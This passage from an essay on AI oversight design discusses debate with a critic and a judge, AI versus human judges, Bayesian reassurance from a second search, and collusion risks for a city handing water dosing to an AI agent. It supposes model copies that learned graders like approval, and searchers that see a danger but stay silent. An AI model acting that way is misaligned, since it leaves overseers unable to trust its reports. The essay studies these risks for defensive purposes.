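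In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. There, it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking after the critic spoke. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect beyond that of the critic's opening statement. These explanations are tentative because there were only five combinations, but they suggest that the city can skip a long debate and spend the money on a judge who has time to check each claim.

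The evidence is mixed on whether people or AI systems should judge such debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 points more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides, and 1.3 points less accurate after hearing a single AI adviser. AI judges playing human characters were 78.5 per cent accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs and found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker AI judges. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The two studies are compatible, because an AI judge can start out more accurate than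 a person and still gain less from a debate.

In all the debate studies, the judge had an answer or a claim to examine. A debate on whether the city's report is complete would give the judge much less to examine, so the second searcher should have to name the missing branch and explain how it could lead to harm. In Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes, a physician reviewed ten notes on which a method that checked one fact at a time disagreed with the best ordinary AI judge. The physician agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all ten. Naming the missing branch is likely to be hardest when the report is nearly complete. Fu and colleagues found that models were worse at spotting deleted lines when fewer were missing.

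### When both searchers say nothing

If the second searcher finds nothing serious, the city has to decide how much that should reassure it. Suppose the city starts with a 30 per cent probability that the report omits a serious branch. The table shows the probability after the second search, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Chance that the second searcher would report a missing serious branch | Probability that the report still lacks one |
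|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 30% |

A shared blind spot moves the city down this table, and a larger reward can't move it back up if the searcher doesn't know that phosphate protects old pipes. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated. The original report left out nine known branches, and the city can estimate its place in the table from how many of them the second searcher finds. If it finds only two, its failure to report other omissions is weak evidence that there are none.

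Two searchers who share an interest are worse than two with opposed interests, because both may see the danger and leave it out. *Refereed Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical result about a learner who has to choose the better of two models with help from two competing advisers, one of them honest. The learner can make a nearly correct choice after checking the truth only once. The result doesn't apply if both advisers lie in the same way. The city is in a worse position than the learner, because it can't check even once what the agent will do over the whole contract.

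Searchers can share an interest without communicating. Two copies of one model may both have learned that graders like approval, and two companies that sell AI agents may both want cities to buy them. Someone can also pay a searcher to stay silent. If the maker of the dosing agent expects to earn $2 million from the contract, it can easily outbid a $500 reward from the city. The city can instead hire several searchers and keep their names secret, so that the maker would have to find and pay every one of them.

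People who would lose from the handover are harder to buy off. The union at the water plant has a strong reason to look for harms that the agent could cause, and its members know the pipes. They also have reason to exaggerate, which the judge can deal with, and to overlook the mistakes that staff make at night. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, another case on Guha and colleagues' list, both companies had to search their own files, so neither could gain from lax rules without helping the other. The city can create a similar balance by paying the union to find omitted harms under the agent, paying the agent's maker to find omitted harms under the present staff, and sending both lists to the same judge.
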